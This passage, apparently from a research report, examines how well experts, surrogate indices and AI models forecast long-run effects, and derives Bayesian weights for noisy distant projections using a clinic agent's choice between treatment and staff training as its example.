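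Individual experts are not very good at predicting which policies will work better. Otis, in *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large trials. Only 65% of individual experts correctly picked the better of two policies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In DellaVigna and Vivalt's data, academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. People who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, so a forecaster's past scores are a better guide to whom to trust than their credentials or confidence.

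AI models may already predict the effects of an action better than most people do. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, and half of them were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a rule that predicts the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for a rule that always predicts zero. Where Vivalt could subtract the noise in the trials' own estimates, the model's error fell to 0.015 and the average-effect rule's to 0.032. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six, 75% to 83% of results fell inside the range that should have contained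 80%.

These figures pool outcomes measured after different delays, so they do not show how accuracy changes with time. The models also worked from detailed plans written by researchers, and forecasts were generally better for studies with longer plans. An agent considering an action that nobody has planned to study would have less information.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

When researchers can't wait for late results, they may be able to use early ones, which statisticians call surrogates, in their place. Doctors, for example, can measure how much an operation shrinks a tumour and use the known relation between tumour size and survival to predict survival. Social programmes usually work through several channels, so the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines many early outcomes into one prediction.

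Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, illustrate it with a trial of cash payments to parents of eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know how the payments affect high school graduation at 18, but they have data only up to age ten. They would proceed as follows:

1. Find records that follow other children from 10 to 18, and fit a model that predicts graduation from school enrolment, test scores and height at ten.
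2. Use the model to predict graduation for each child in the trial.
3. Subtract the average prediction for children whose parents received nothing from the average for those whose parents received cash.

Suppose the model adds 30 percentage points to a child's predicted chance of graduating if the child is enrolled at age ten, and 10 points for each standard deviation of test score. If the payments raised enrolment by 5 percentage points and scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.05 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5 points.

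*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. First, the groups in the trial must be comparable, which randomisation ensures. Second, early and late outcomes must be related in the same way in the trial as in the other records. Third, the early outcomes and the children's background characteristics must capture everything about the payments that affects graduation. This third assumption, called surrogacy, is the hardest to satisfy. It fails if the payments also improve social skills that nobody measured, or if something unmeasured, such as parents' ambition, affects both test scores and graduation.

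Bernard (2020), an earlier paper of the same title, tested the method on Colombian trials that paid students to stay in education. The surrogate estimates for year 12 always fell within the trials' margins of error when they used all the early outcomes, some from as late as year eight, but were close to zero, far from the real effect, when they used only school enrolment from years two to four. Nearly all the predictive power came from knowing whether students had entered higher education by year eight. Bernard concludes that the method works well over four or five years but poorly over about ten. This may be because useful early outcomes are scarcer over the longer gap. Some of the successful predictions were also easy to get right, because two of the three payment schemes had almost no long-run effect.

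The 2023 paper covers nine trials of programmes including cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy in Latin America, Africa and South Asia. Bernard and colleagues removed the outcomes from 5 to 20 years after each programme, used a surrogate index to estimate the long-run effects from early outcomes, and compared the estimates with the measured effects. Whichever statistical technique they used, the surrogate index underestimated positive long-run effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. An error of that size equals a quarter of GoBifo's effect on infrastructure in 2016.

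The surrogate estimates were also less noisy, with standard errors averaging 52% of those from the real late outcomes, because they leave out chance events in later years that have nothing to do with the programme. If we take the two averages at face value and call the real estimate's standard error SE, the expected squared error is 0.05² + (0.52 × SE)² for the surrogate estimate and SE² for the real one. The surrogate estimate has the lower expected squared error when SE is above about 0.06, so in a small trial, predicting the late outcome from early data can be more accurate than measuring it.

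The nine trials did not settle whether the bias grows with the gap between early and late outcomes. Bernard's *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* (Rethink Priorities) separately estimates how the noise grows over 1 to 20 years, which bears on how much weight distant effects should get. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), an agent can test its own surrogate index with a single long experiment, but building one from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. Even with many experiments, an early outcome can seem more predictive than it is when early effects are small, because a group that is healthier by chance will look good on both early and late outcomes.

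### Why people aim too high and the surrogate index too low

The two biases probably have unrelated causes. The surrogate index misses any part of an effect that occurs through unmeasured channels. Bernard and colleagues also attribute its bias to the model fitted in the first step, which tends to understate how much late outcomes vary. Both problems pull estimates towards zero, which makes them too low when the real effect is positive, as most were. In an online discussion of the paper, one author said that this explanation fits the results but that they could not be sure the bias is always towards zero.

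People may be too optimistic partly because studies that find large effects are easier to publish, so anyone who takes the literature at face value will expect too much. This would fit with *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), which found that behavioural scientists overestimate both how well interventions work and how often published findings hold up when other researchers repeat them. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters remained too optimistic even after learning that a pilot had found no effect, and self-described experts were the most resistant to this news. Researchers also tend to test the programmes that look most promising, so the optimizer's curse may add to the problem.

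Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That may be sensible for programmes like the nine they studied, but it is risky as a general rule. Suppose a tutoring scheme raises test scores for a year and the gain then fades. In ordinary records, children with high scores usually have lasting advantages, so a model fitted to those records would overestimate the tutoring's long-term effect.

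An agent therefore cannot correct both kinds of forecast with the same penalty. Expert forecasts of a programme's effects probably need shrinking, but shrinking a surrogate estimate that is already too low would make it less accurate.

### Effects that trials do not measure

The longest of these nine trials lasted only 20 years. *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* (Bouguen, Huang and colleagues) reports that researchers had followed up relatively few development trials over the long run. The trials they did follow up may not be typical, because they have less reason to return to a programme that seemed to fail early.

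Trials also cover only the people and outcomes that researchers decide to track. A trial of the clinic's training programme might record infant deaths and vaccinations at 40 clinics but would probably miss any effects on migration or local politics. If workers left the untrained clinics to join the trained ones, researchers would even count the harm to the untrained clinics as a benefit of training.

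Some effects depend on events that nobody has thought of when a trial begins. In 2005, GoBifo's researchers and staff listed 12 kinds of effect to look for, none of them about epidemics. The 2014 Ebola outbreak then killed more than 4,000 people in Sierra Leone. When the researchers returned in 2016, they added questions about how villages had responded, which they could not have done if the outbreak had come two years later. GoBifo villages scored 0.04 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of knowledge and response, with a standard error of 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

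## Measuring an AI agent's own accuracy

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. No system built in 2026 can have a record on questions that take years to resolve. Testing a model on past events is the usual substitute, but it can greatly overstate the model's accuracy. Many projected results also depend on the agent carrying out a long plan without a serious mistake, and that ability needs a different kind of test.

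### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots (automated forecasting programs). In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, and no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). In late August, a bot led with 661 points, and humans were close behind in second and third with 621 and 588, according to standings reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

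Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. However, a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points in summer 2026, and the four highest-scoring individuals were all human. The tie applies only to the best bots, and someone building an agent for a clinic cannot assume that it will match those bots.

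ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

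Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It says in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. It also points out that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices that the model saw. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, but if an agent owes its good score to copying market prices, it would do worse at the clinic, where there is no prediction market for how many nurses will leave next year.

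### What the scores show about longer horizons

The questions behind these scores resolved within months. ForecastBench also has questions about more distant dates, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and most of those had short horizons. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), gives Brier scores at four horizons for superforecasters and for the best model at the time.

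| Forecast horizon | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 106 | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| 30 days | 112 | 0.163 | 0.121 |
| 90 days | 110 | 0.151 | 0.172 |
| 180 days | 169 | 0.110 | 0.082 |

Both the model and the people scored better at 180 days than at 30, but the more distant future is probably not easier to predict. The rows contain different numbers of questions, and therefore different mixes, which can produce the same selection effect as on the hobbyist forecasting sites. Without a baseline for each row, the table cannot show how much skill either of them lost.

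*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) avoided the first problem by asking about the same events at different times. Ten models forecast 150 questions from the prediction market Kalshi at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. The models came closest to matching the market's accuracy early on and fell furthest behind it shortly before the questions were resolved.

The baseline here is the market price, which also becomes more accurate as news arrives, so a model can improve as the date approaches and still fall further behind the market. If the market's Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.05 while a model's falls from 0.21 to 0.10, the model has become much more accurate, but its disadvantage has grown from 0.01 to 0.05. The smaller disadvantage at longer range therefore doesn't show that AI forecasts are more accurate further ahead. Measured against a fixed base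 rate, the same forecasts would show skill increasing as the date approached.

Even a few days can change a model's measured accuracy. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scored models' forecasts of economic statistics on a scale where zero matches the consensus of economists. When the researchers used each model's median forecast from one day before publication, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from −0.029 to −0.132, below that of a simple statistical method, while GPT-5's score hardly changed. None of these results shows how accuracy changes over years.

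They also mostly concern state forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Even a good answer to such a question may not be an effect forecast, because voters may elect the Democrats when the economy is already weak.

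The institute is developing a test that uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes, which they can't do with an election. Until results arrive, the best evidence on how well AI forecasts effects is Vivalt's finding that GPT-6 Astra, working from a detailed plan, predicted the results of economics studies better than simple rules did.

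### How answers leak into a test

Researchers who do not want to wait for events often use backtesting, giving a model only the information available at some past date and asking it what happened next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into such a test.

The first leak is logical, because a model can sometimes deduce the answer from the date of the test. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can answer "no" without forecasting anything, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have marked "yes" as correct. Paleka and colleagues found that models could deduce the answers in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another. To prevent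 this, testers should use only questions for which they could already have confirmed any possible answer.

Search engines cause another leak. Web pages are edited without their dates being updated, and the ranking of results reflects what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", limiting results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic. A model would learn from this that something was going to happen there.

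The model's training data may also include events from after its official training cutoff, the date when that data supposedly ends. The safest assumption is that the data may cover anything that happened before the model's release.

A high rank on a leaderboard can also come from luck. Suppose half the questions in a test depend on who wins an election. A model that picks one winner and answers those questions accordingly has an even chance of an outstanding score, and is more likely to come first than a calibrated model that gives each candidate 50%. The clinic would have the same problem with an agent that assumed the ministry would renew its funding and based every other forecast on that.

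In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) ran a careful backtest that asked eight recent models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The models could search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, as well as live web pages screened by a separate model. The screening model saw neither the questions nor the answers, and it withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it reviewed.

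Access to both sources improved every model's accuracy. The archive alone, which could not contain later news, produced about four-fifths of the improvement, so leaked answers explain little of it. However, the test's makers wrote some of the questions when they could already see the outcomes, which is a weakness of the test.

### Why one score is not enough

The best of these agents had a squared error only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always answers 50%. Accuracy also varied greatly between subjects. The average model's results correspond to a Brier score of roughly 0.14 on health but 0.26 on culture, which is slightly worse than always answering 50%. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models on average did worse than always answering 50%, whether or not they could look anything up.

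Newer models are not always more accurate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models, without access to news, on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the later questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less accurate than the older Opus 4.1. Geopolitics was the newer model's worst subject, at 0.229, but the older model's best, at 0.102. Only 34 questions covered geopolitics, so the size of that difference is uncertain, but anyone who replaces an agent's model should measure the agent's accuracy again.

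A low score also does not guarantee useful skill. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single model had a low Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions, but this was worse than the 0.076 of a calibrated forecast from outside the model. The model's forecasts were still useful, since combining them with the outside forecast using the study's method reduced the error to 0.073.

#### When news makes forecasts worse

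Access to news improves forecasts on average, but not on every question. In the test by Wang and colleagues, research moved forecasts from worse than a 50% guess to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. Some models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch date on social media, than to a newer official statement. In other cases the published consensus was wrong. For example, every box-office forecast overestimated one film's opening, so reading more of them could not help.

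Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, ran a smaller test with four older models and up to ten news extracts per question. With the extracts, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so each change amounts to seven questions.

The models' explanations show how this can happen. One model correctly rated it unlikely that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then reversed its forecast after reading headlines about a likely increase. Another correctly predicted whether applications to MATS, a training programme, would open in March, but switched to the wrong answer after reading about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

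Among Wang and colleagues' eight models, those that read more pages gained more accuracy from research. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without research, but when the models could search, it read less than one page per question and three others were more accurate. Its stated probabilities were also less well calibrated than those of GPT-6 Astra, which had a similar overall score. A model's published score is therefore weak evidence of how accurate an agent will be if it uses the same model with different tools or instructions.

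### Drawing the agent's skill curve

The clinic can measure its agent's accuracy in the same way as a human forecaster's. It can ask the same questions at several horizons, fit a curve to the agent's margin over the best simple rule, and end the curve at the longest horizon with real results. The questions should come from the forecasts that its decisions depend on, such as staff departures, patient numbers and the effect of training on infant deaths, and each question should have a date and an agreed source for the answer. The clinic should keep the agent's model, search tools and instructions the same throughout the test and hide everything published after each forecast date. It should score the agent both with and without access to news.

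Accuracy at long horizons is hard to measure, because a clean backtest can only cover the time between the end of the model's training data and today. In December 2026, a model whose training data ends in June 2026 can be tested on forecasts up to about six months ahead. The clinic's private records may allow longer tests, because they aren't in the training data, but that data will still show whether an epidemic or a recession came after the forecast date.

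To measure accuracy at a two-year horizon, the clinic could test a model whose training ended in 2024, but that would measure an old agent. It could instead record the current agent's forecasts now and score them in 2028, but by then the clinic will probably be using another agent. Doing both seems sensible. If each new model forecasts better than the last at six months, the clinic can check whether the older models also improved at two years before assuming that the newest has.

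The test also needs enough questions. The margins of error in Li and colleagues' results imply that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the agent's lead over the simple rule varies as much from question to question, the standard error of its average lead is 0.2/√N, where N is the number of independent questions. A true average lead of 0.02 would therefore be hard to distinguish from zero with 100 questions, where the standard error is 0.02, and only just detectable with 400, where it is 0.01.

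Suppose the clinic measures margins of 0.057 at 6 months, 0.040 at 12 and 0.020 at 24. A straight line fits these results to within 0.003, and so does a curve that halves every year. No realistic number of questions would be enough to tell which is right. The line reaches zero after about 34 months, while the curve still gives a margin of 0.010 at three years and never reaches zero. The data support a reliable range of at least 24 months, provided the last margin is distinguishable from zero, but they don't show what happens after that.

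### When the result depends on many later steps

A forecast that training will save lives may assume that the agent hires the instructors, arranges cover for absent staff and pays everyone on time. The agent may be right about what a well-run programme would achieve but fail to run the programme well.

Suppose a plan has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of what came before, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The probabilities multiply, so the agent completes the plan with probability p^n. If p is 0.99, the chance of completing a 100-step plan is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

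If the clinic's programme needed 100 such steps before any benefits arrived, its 240 units would have an expected value of about 88, less than the 100 units from treatment. This loss depends on the number of steps rather than on time, since a plan might need 100 steps in an afternoon or three in 20 years. The agent should therefore account for the loss in the probability of success, not in the weight w(t).

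Setting p^n equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), the length of the longest plan the agent can complete at that success rate.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase task length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length from 69 steps to about 138, though it looks like almost no progress on a test of single steps.

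They then tested models on a task that needs no planning. Each model had a list of words with a number for each, and had to look up the words it was given and keep a running total of their numbers. GPT-5 could process 2,176 words in one go and get the right total at least 80% of the time, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Real projects have less predictable steps, so success on this task does not guarantee success on them.

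### Accuracy per step is not constant

Sinha and colleagues found that when models answered without reasoning first, their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more mistakes the history contained, the more the model made afterwards. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

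Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of artificial task. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve, p^n, fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. The better fit does not show that p, the accuracy per step, was constant. In long tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered after a mistake.

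Short tests can therefore greatly overestimate how well an agent will do on longer tasks. On a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool, one model succeeded every time at four steps and 87% of the time at eight. If its accuracy per step had stayed at the eight-step level, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time at 16 steps, but it succeeded only 13% of the time.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, treat the risk of a mistake as rising steadily with each step. They tested AI models on puzzles that require keeping exact track of a changing state. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. If its accuracy per step had stayed constant, it would have solved 47% of the longer puzzles. With the values they use for GPT-4o, the error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points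 per step, so success falls to 50% after 22 steps, compared with about 34 steps at a constant 2%. On one set of puzzles, accuracy rose from 17–42% to 76–94% when models could pass the exact calculations to a program.

Averaging accuracy over different tasks can also make an agent underestimate its success over many steps. Mittal reports a mean accuracy per step of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61^8 is 2%. The higher figure may come from averaging over models and tasks with very different accuracy. If an agent's accuracy per step is 1 on half of its tasks and 0.5 on the other half, the mean of 0.75 predicts 10% success at eight steps. The real figure is about 50%, because the easy tasks always succeed and the hard ones almost always fail. An agent therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of task, as it does for each kind of forecast.

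### What changes when the agent can correct mistakes

The formula p^n treats every mistake as final, but many mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right, a check catches 90% of its mistakes, and the agent retries those steps once with the same accuracy. The chance of getting a step right becomes 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 99.9%. Catching and retrying mistakes therefore raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 90%.

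An agent can measure its own accuracy only if its checks catch mistakes it would otherwise miss. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their own answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from causing later ones. An outside check, such as comparing a clinic's payments with its bank statement, is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake. The check also has to happen before the mistake causes harm that is hard to undo. The agent can correct a wrong date in a timetable later, but a nurse who has resigned after two missed salaries may not come back.

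Removing old mistakes from the history an agent sees is a less certain remedy. It helped the models that answered without reasoning first in Sinha and colleagues' test. But in Mittal's study, shortening the history made agents' success rates fall faster as tasks grew longer, perhaps because it also removed information they needed.

The clinic should therefore measure how often its agent completes whole tasks of different lengths, rather than calculate this from its accuracy on single steps. Errors build up in simulated futures much as they do in real tasks. To test recovery, the clinic can put deliberate mistakes, such as a double booking or a missing invoice, into trial runs and count how many the agent finds and repairs before they would do harm.

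## Turning falling accuracy into smaller weights on distant effects

An agent that knows how noisy its estimates are at each forecast horizon can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight to give each one. In the simplest case, the weight on an estimate for year t is 1/(1 + at), where a measures how fast the noise grows. Gabaix and Laibson derived this formula for agents that have no preference for the present. Applying these weights can reverse a choice even when the benefits last only 20 years. However, the weights depend as much on the agent's prior as on the noise, and the prior is harder to measure.

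### Deriving the weight

Suppose an agent wants to know u, the benefit an act will yield in year t. Its prior for u is normal with mean zero and variance P, so before it looks into the act, it considers a benefit and a harm of the same size equally likely. It then makes a projection, s, which equals u plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and a variance N(t) that grows with t.

Bayes' rule weights the prior mean and the projection by their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

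best estimate = (0 × 1/P + s × 1/N(t)) / (1/P + 1/N(t)) = s / (1 + N(t)/P)

The agent should count half of the projected benefit if the noise variance equals the prior variance, and a quarter if the noise variance is three times as large.

Gabaix and Laibson concentrate on the case where the noise variance grows in a straight line, N(t) = kt. This happens when each further year adds an independent error of the same typical size, because the variances of independent errors add up. Writing a for k/P, the yearly growth of the noise variance divided by the prior variance, gives

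best estimate = s / (1 + at)

The weight falls to a half after 1/a years and to a tenth after 9/a years. If this year's estimate is also noisy, with noise variance b times the prior variance, the weight becomes 1/(1 + b + at).

The yearly discount rate declines with time. After t years, the weight falls at a rate of a/(1 + at) a year, so if a is 0.1, the rate is 10% at the start, 5% after ten years and 3.3% after 20. Gabaix and Laibson prove that the rate declines whenever the noise variance grows linearly or more slowly. A constant rate would require the variance to grow exponentially, which they consider a heroic assumption.

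### The clinic's choice

The clinic's agent is choosing between treatment, worth 100 units now, and training, which it projects will yield 12 units a year for 20 years, starting next year. Suppose the yearly benefits of comparable programmes average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 units, so the prior variance is 100. If the noise variance grows by 10 each year, then a = 0.1, and the typical projection error is about 3 units for year 1 and 14 for year 20. If it grows by 30 each year, then a = 0.3, and the typical errors are about 5 and 24 units.

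| Year | Projected benefit | Benefit counted if a = 0.1 | Benefit counted if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 12 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 12 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 12 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| All 20 years | 240 | 128 | 73 |

The agent should therefore fund the training if a is 0.1 and the treatment if a is 0.3. The two options are equally good when a is about 0.17, so the clinic needs only good reason to think that a is above or below 0.17.

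This calculation treats each year's benefit as a separate unknown. If a programme that works in year 1 will probably still work in year 20, the more accurate early projections also help predict later years. Similarly, in an extension of Gabaix and Laibson's model, the current value of something predicts its future value better when that value is more persistent. In the extreme case where the true benefit is the same every year, the agent has only one number to estimate and should give all 20 years the same weight. The yearly discount is right only for doubts that grow with time, such as whether the trained workers will stay.

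### Why this looks like impatience

An observer could mistake these weights for a preference for the present. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a social scientist who knows the true value of every reward and records an agent's choices, but does not realise that the agent can only estimate those values. The social scientist would infer that the agent discounts future rewards, with a discount function that exactly matches the weights.

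The agent may appear to change its mind. Suppose a is 0.1, and the agent projects 100 units from one benefit and 150 from another that arrives ten years later. If the first is available now, the agent compares 100 with 150/2 = 75 and takes the first. If both are 20 years further away, it compares 100/3 ≈ 33 with 150/4 ≈ 38 and prefers the second. People who prefer the present show the same reversal, and some want to bind themselves in advance to avoid giving in to temptation. An agent with noisy forecasts doesn't have this reason to bind itself, because its later choice will rest on better estimates.

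Information should affect people's choices differently under the two explanations. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Liebman and Luttmer, who explained to older American workers how delaying retirement would raise their Social Security payments. A year later, the share of them working was 4 percentage points higher than in a comparison group. People's measured discount rates are also only weakly correlated across different kinds of decision, which is hard to explain if each person has one general level of patience. Neither finding rules out some real impatience, and Gabaix and Laibson expect both explanations to apply to people. Some planning algorithms also use a lower discount factor, but only to limit the damage from errors in their models.

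### When distant effects wash out

According to the "washing out" hypothesis, forecasts get worse so quickly that an act's near-term effects should usually decide whether to do it, even if its distant effects look much larger. Duncan Webb modelled this idea, and Bernard describes and estimates the model in the full report for Rethink Priorities. In the model, an altruist who values all years equally receives an unbiased projection of an act's benefit in each future year. Projections for later years are noisier and the prior is centred on zero, so the altruist multiplies each projection by the weight derived above and adds up the results.

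Suppose one project is forecast to produce 100 units a year for 60 years, and another to produce nothing for 300 years and then 50 units a year until year 1,000. At face value, they are worth 6,000 and 35,000 units. If a is 1/60, they are worth about 4,100 and 3,200, and the altruist should choose the first. If the noise grows a tenth as fast, they are worth about 5,700 and 17,300, and the altruist should choose the second. Whether distant effects wash out therefore depends on how fast the noise grows.

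Bernard measured this growth in eight development trials, using surrogate-index forecasts, which predict late effects from early outcomes. Bernard first corrected the forecasts for their average bias, since only unbiased errors can be used to measure noise. Bernard then compared forecasts of the same effect at different horizons, so that differences in difficulty between questions could not distort the result.

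The noise variance grew by 0.0009 a year, measured in squared standard deviations of the outcomes. Bernard set the prior variance to 0.054, the variance of the effects that the trials eventually found. Dividing the yearly growth in noise variance by the prior variance gives *a* ≈ 0.016, allowing for rounding. At that rate, a projection keeps 76% of its weight after 20 years, 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. The report's introduction also gives 1,600 and 18,000 years for the 10% and 1% levels, but these don't match its table of results and are apparently left over from an earlier calculation.

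With this value of a, the clinic's training programme would be worth about 207 units. With the fastest straight-line growth Bernard considers, equivalent to an a of about 0.11, it would still be worth 124. But the clinic should hesitate to borrow these figures, because Bernard's forecasts drew on detailed data about each trial's participants, and the statistical model assumed that forecasts with a horizon of zero contain no error. An agent's projection from a spreadsheet and a few published studies could be very noisy even for next year.

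### How much depends on the shape of the curve

The estimate of 0.0009 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.0013 to 0.0031. Since the interval includes zero, the noise may not have grown at all, in which case distant effects would lose no weight. Bernard also tried curves that bend upwards or downwards.

| Assumed growth of the noise variance | Years until weight is 10% | Years until weight is 1% |
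|---|---|---|
| Straight line, central estimate | 561 | 6,168 |
| Straight line, upper end of the interval | 158 | 1,735 |
| Straight line, upper end without the correction for difficulty | 84 | 923 |
| Speeding up, in proportion to t^1.5 | 68 | 337 |
| Slowing down, in proportion to t^(2/3) | 13,276 | 484,318 |

The last two rows somewhat exaggerate the uncertainty about the curve's shape. Bernard kept the figure of 0.0009 and changed only the exponent, so the curves agree in year 1, but by year 20 the weight is 41% on the faster curve and 89% on the slower one. If all three curves instead agree at year 10, in the middle of the data, the weight falls to 10% after about 150 years on the faster curve and 4,200 on the slower one. That range is still very wide, and 20 years of trials cannot narrow it much.

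The shape of the curve also determines whether an agent can safely ignore the far future. Suppose the clinic's training yielded 12 units a year for ever, and a is 0.1. If the noise variance grows in a straight line, the programme is worth 128 units after 20 years, 360 after 200 and 631 after 2,000. The total keeps rising, though ever more slowly, so no planning horizon covers nearly all of it. If the variance starts at the same level but grows in proportion to t^1.5, the total never exceeds 135 units. In general, the total is finite when the exponent of t is above 1 and infinite when it is 1 or less. This assumes that the yearly benefit stays the same. If it grew over time, accuracy would have to fall faster to offset that growth.

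A projection's noise can also level off. If its error variance stops growing at twice the prior variance, the weight never falls below a third. This might happen with a quantity that fluctuates around a stable average, such as yearly rainfall, for which a forecast for year 50 is hardly worse than one for year 10.

### What the prior does to the weight

So far the prior variance, P, has been the same for every year. But the weight depends on N(t)/P, so a change in P over time would also affect the weight. In a comment on Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities, Vasco Grilo called this a crucial consideration. Grilo first suggested that the prior variance grows as fast as the noise, which would mean that distance alone is no reason to discount a projection. Grilo later revised the comment to argue that the prior variance shrinks instead, because an act can probably make a much bigger difference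 ten years from now than ten million years from now. Bernard agreed that the choice of prior deserves more work but doubted that it was crucial.

It would be for the clinic. The table uses the same noise each time, with *a* = 0.1 in year 1, and changes only the prior variance.

| Prior variance | Weight in year 20 | Value of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to t | 91% | 218 |
| Stays constant | 33% | 128 |
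| Shrinks in proportion to 1/t | 2% | 48 |

Some discount remains even in the first case, but it is 9% in every year. In the last case, the agent should fund the treatment.

The prior variance for year 20 measures how widely the true effects of programmes like this one differ after 20 years. If benefits usually fade, most effects will be close to zero and the variance will be small. Effects that build on themselves, such as migration to a district with better health care, would make the variance grow. The clinic could estimate the variance at each delay by taking the variance of past programmes' measured effects and subtracting the part that comes from measurement error. Few programmes have results after 20 years, so the 20-year estimate would be rough.

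The prior's mean matters as well. If it is m rather than zero, the best estimate becomes

m + (s − m)/(1 + at)

and distant projections move towards m. Gabaix and Laibson give an example with m equal to 1 and a equal to 0.1. On average, the agent's estimate of a true benefit of 3 declines with distance, as under ordinary discounting. A true benefit of 0.5 seems larger the further away it is. A true harm of −1 seems to shrink, reaches zero at year 10 and looks like a benefit after that.

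A prior mean above zero can reverse the clinic's decision again. With a at 0.3 and a prior mean of zero, the training was worth 73 units. If similar programmes yield an average of 5 units a year, and the clinic uses that as the prior mean, the training is worth about 143. A prior mean of 2 units a year is enough to make it worth as much as the treatment.

A starting mean of zero is sensible when an act is as likely to do harm as good, or when the agent measures its value against an alternative that is probably just as good. Bernard adds that the right mean depends on how the option reached the agent. If someone has already screened a list of programmes and kept the promising ones, the agent should start with a mean above zero for those, but the screener should have started closer to zero.

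### When the distributions are not normal

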